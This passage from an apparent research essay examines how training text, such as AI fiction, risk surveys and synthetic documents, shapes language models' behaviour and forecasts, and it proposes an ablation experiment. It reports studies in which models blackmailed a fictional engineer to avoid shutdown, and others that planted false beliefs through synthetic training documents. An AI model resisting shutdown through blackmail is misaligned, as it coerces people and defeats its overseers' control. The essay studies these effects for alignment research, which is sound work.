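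| Training text | Base model, matching questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on the textbook questions. The effect was weaker after post-training, with the gap between the first and last models falling from 36 points to 25. The assistants in this comparison were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

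The evidence that bad examples make models worse is less convincing. Choosing at random would give a score of 50%, so the base models that scored 45% and 51% may have had almost no preference. After post-training, the model with added harmful examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. But when Tice and colleagues added the harmful examples only in a short final stage of base training, the base model's score rose to 73.5%, and the assistant's was still 43%. The effect of a document depends on when the model trains on it, and post-training can weaken or reverse that effect.

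Tice and colleagues also rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion. Training on these stories reduced harmful choices much less than training on the synthetic documents did. The documents were closer to the test questions, and most of a novel is plot and scenery. For the same reasons, a novel about an AI takeover might affect a model's probability estimates less, word for word, than an article that states a probability.

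Training each of the four models took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so Tice and colleagues trained each one only once. Their error estimates cover differences between prompt formats but not between training runs. They also didn't train a model on added documents that discussed AI without showing it behaving well or badly.

A later experiment suggests that such a control matters. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the good examples and another on 230,000 of the harmful ones. They then trained both copies, and a third that had seen neither set, to reason about mathematics and code. On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the three differed in the expected order. On most of the conversational tests, the two copies trained on extra documents did about equally well, and both did at least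 as well as the third. One explanation OpenAI offers is that any text about AI misconduct makes the issue more salient to a model, whatever the AI in the text decides to do. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three had similar average scores.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects pretraining text to matter less over time. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that developers will devote a growing share of their computing to post-training, which will probably shape models' values more as a result. It concedes that no formal argument shows that a larger share of computing leads to more influence on values.

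Later training can also change a model's behaviour much more than the views it professes. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A forecast is closer to a professed view than to conduct, so pretraining might have a more lasting effect on forecasts than the behavioural tests suggest, though one experiment about a fictional trading company is limited evidence for this.

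### Whether science fiction taught Claude to blackmail

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They had a language model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not specifically about blackmail or similar temptations. A base model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts misbehaved significantly less in the test scenarios than one trained on the transcripts alone. Training on a larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

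Kutasov and colleagues also hypothesise that the misconduct arose because the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI to behave. They think it "most likely learned" this expectation from science fiction. They have some evidence for the first claim. In one scenario, Claude behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if it had partly stepped out of its trained character. Reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour reduced misconduct, which counts against the idea that such training had caused it.

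None of this shows that fiction was the source. Training on the stories could reduce blackmail wherever the model had learned it, and articles about AI risk describe the same behaviour as novels do. Grosse and colleagues' influence estimates linked a refusal to be shut down to science fiction, but they linked other replies to such articles. To test the hypothesis directly, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without science fiction. The comparison model received no extra documents, so some of the improvement may have come from additional text about AI of any kind. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain.

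Some news reports presented the hypothesis as a finding. Leistner's Euronews article did so in its headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, although it quotes a more careful statement beginning "We believe". Leslie wrote on IFLScience that, according to the team's latest results, the culprit was science fiction writers. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) kept the qualification that Anthropic "thinks" this is the cause. In its own statement, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include essays and forum posts as well as fiction.

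### News diets and reports of human bias

An earlier study changed the training text and measured opinions instead of conduct. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) took BERT, a much older language model than today's assistants, and trained it further on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or NPR. They gave it statements with a missing word, such as one about closing most businesses that could be completed with "necessary" or "unnecessary", and measured the probability it assigned to each word. They compared these probabilities with survey answers from people who named that outlet as their main source of news. The correlation was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for BERT without the news training.

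So a modest amount of new text moved the model's answers towards the opinions of that text's audience. The news may not have formed those opinions, since people also choose outlets they agree with. Chu and colleagues found that the method also had some predictive power for consumer confidence surveys. Those surveys include questions about the economy in the coming year, which is as close as any of these experiments comes to a forecast.

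Text in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They described a fictitious experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, then offered the models the same coin-toss bets. Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains when the experiment's participants were loss-averse, and about 0.94 times as heavily when they were keen to gamble. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, but less. The effect was practically the same whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

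Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts of real papers that present loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's weight on losses was 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which makes this result less surprising. But longer reading can also shift a model's opinions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 27.2% shift in Grok 4's stated political beliefs after it had read texts from the opposing side. Mentioning a survey of AI researchers in a question about extinction is therefore likely to affect the answer, even if the survey was small or the prompt calls the researchers biased.

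### A future imagined from 1930

These experiments measure conduct, self-descriptions, choices, or opinions mostly about the present. A model that has almost no information from after 1930 provides a case in which different training data went with a different imagined future. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes this model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked about the world in 2026, the model predicted that Europe would have a billion inhabitants, railways would cross the continent, and steamships would link London and New York in ten days. It also described a second world war as unlikely, while warning of "smouldering animosities" in Europe.

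By 1930 the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the steamships the model described for 2026 are slower than the real ones of its own time. This suggests that the model was repeating older writing about progress instead of extrapolating from the latest facts it had. But this is only one answer, and post-training with modern Claude models may have affected it.

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern counterpart, *talkie-web-13b-base*, which is available from talkie-lm for controlled comparisons. It has the same design and was trained on the same number of tokens, taken from the modern web. It would be easy to ask both base models about 2100, but this wouldn't show which kind of writing caused any difference in their answers, because every kind differs between the two corpora. The old text also contains many scanning errors and, by mistake, some later facts, including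 details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

One advantage of historical models is that many questions nobody could check in 1930 now have answers. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces a similar model with a 1913 cut-off and a test set of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Researchers could use such models to test whether long-range answers that copy the writing of their time are less accurate than those that don't.

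### Designing the missing experiment

Nobody seems to have removed one kind of writing about the future from a model's training data, or added more of it, and then asked the model long-range questions. The experiment should cover four kinds of text: reports of AI risk surveys, fiction about AI, futurist writing, and forum posts and comments about AI. For each kind, researchers would train one model without it and one with several times the usual amount.

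The experiment would also need three controls: a model trained on the unaltered corpus, one trained with a random selection of documents replaced by other text, and one trained with extra neutral documents about AI, such as explanations of speech recognition. A twelfth model would be trained with all four kinds of text removed, because different kinds can contain the same claim. If a 10% risk of extinction appears in both survey reports and essays, removing only one of them might not change the model's answer, but removing both would.

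Adding a kind of text to the training data shows whether it can change a model's forecasts, and removing it shows whether the forecasts depend on it now. We can already guess that adding text will change them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim in rough numerical estimates that depended on it only indirectly, and it usually defended the claim when another model argued against it. The method was less reliable for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. A 30% chance of extinction doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so enough documents asserting it would very likely raise a model's estimate. Removing text would therefore be more informative, but it requires a complete pretraining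 run, whereas researchers can add documents at the end of one.

The removal has to be narrow, so it would be better to cut only the sentences that give a probability or a date, wherever they occur, and leave the rest of each article. Tice and colleagues removed nearly everything about AI, and their filtered model's answers on a personality test moved closer to random choice. A model like that might give an odd estimate of extinction risk simply because its training data contained so little about AI.

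Researchers could also keep the survey reports and change only the figures, following the approach of Wu and colleagues. They would train one model on reports that put researchers' median estimate at 1% and another on the same reports with 25%. If a₁ and a₂₅ are the two models' median answers, then

influence of the figure = [logit(a₂₅) − logit(a₁)] / [logit(0.25) − logit(0.01)]

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A value of 1 means that the answers follow the published figure completely, and 0 means that they ignore it. If the models answered 12% and 8%, the value would be 0.13, so most of the estimate would have some other origin.

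All the models should get the same questions. Kauk's extinction question, without the list of causes, is an obvious choice. Others could ask when machines will do every task better than people, how many people will be religious in 2050, and what daily life will be like then. A question about sea level would serve as a check, since removing AI fiction should not change the answer. Researchers should ask each base model these questions in many wordings and separate conversations, then do the same after each stage of post-training.

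The main obstacle is computing time. At 20,000 processor hours each, the twelve models would take 240,000 hours to train once and 720,000 to train three times. The repeats are necessary because chance differences between training runs could hide small effects. Suppose the logit of a model's answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. With three runs of each model, the difference in logit between two kinds of model would have a standard error of 0.24. A real increase from 10% to 12% shifts the logit by only 0.2, so the experiment would probably miss it.

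### What each source predicts

| Main source | Estimate of extinction risk | Description of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys and forecasts | Follows altered survey figures; varies more without survey reports | Hardly changes when survey reports do |
| Popular opinion | Changes mainly with the forum posts and comments | Mentions everyday worries such as lost jobs less often without them |
| Fiction about AI | Loses many of its very high and very low answers without fiction | Has fewer rebellious machines and villains without fiction |
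| Futurist writing | Moves towards futurists' own estimates as their share grows | Makes technology the driver of progress less often without it |
| Post-training | Differs between base models but not between the assistants made from them | The same pattern |
| Reasoning from facts | Stays the same across training sets but changes with facts in the prompt | Changes only where those facts matter |

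If all the assistants agreed, the cause could be either post-training or reasoning. To find out which, researchers could add to the prompt evidence that a reliable method of controlling AI exists, which should lower the estimate only if the assistant reasons from facts. They could also post-train the same base model in two different ways, which should change the answer if post-training is the cause.

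The 10% may well come from a mixture of two causes, a familiar published figure and post-training that makes answers more uniform. If so, the base models' answers should scatter widely around a centre that shifts when the published figures change, and the assistants' answers should cluster near the same centre.

A first test would take little work, because Tice and colleagues have released their models and anyone could ask the four they compared the extinction question. If the model trained without most discussion of AI gave the same range of estimates as the others, it would be hard to argue that the estimates come from what people have written about AI. The models are small, so it would be sensible to check first that they give consistent probabilities for ordinary events.
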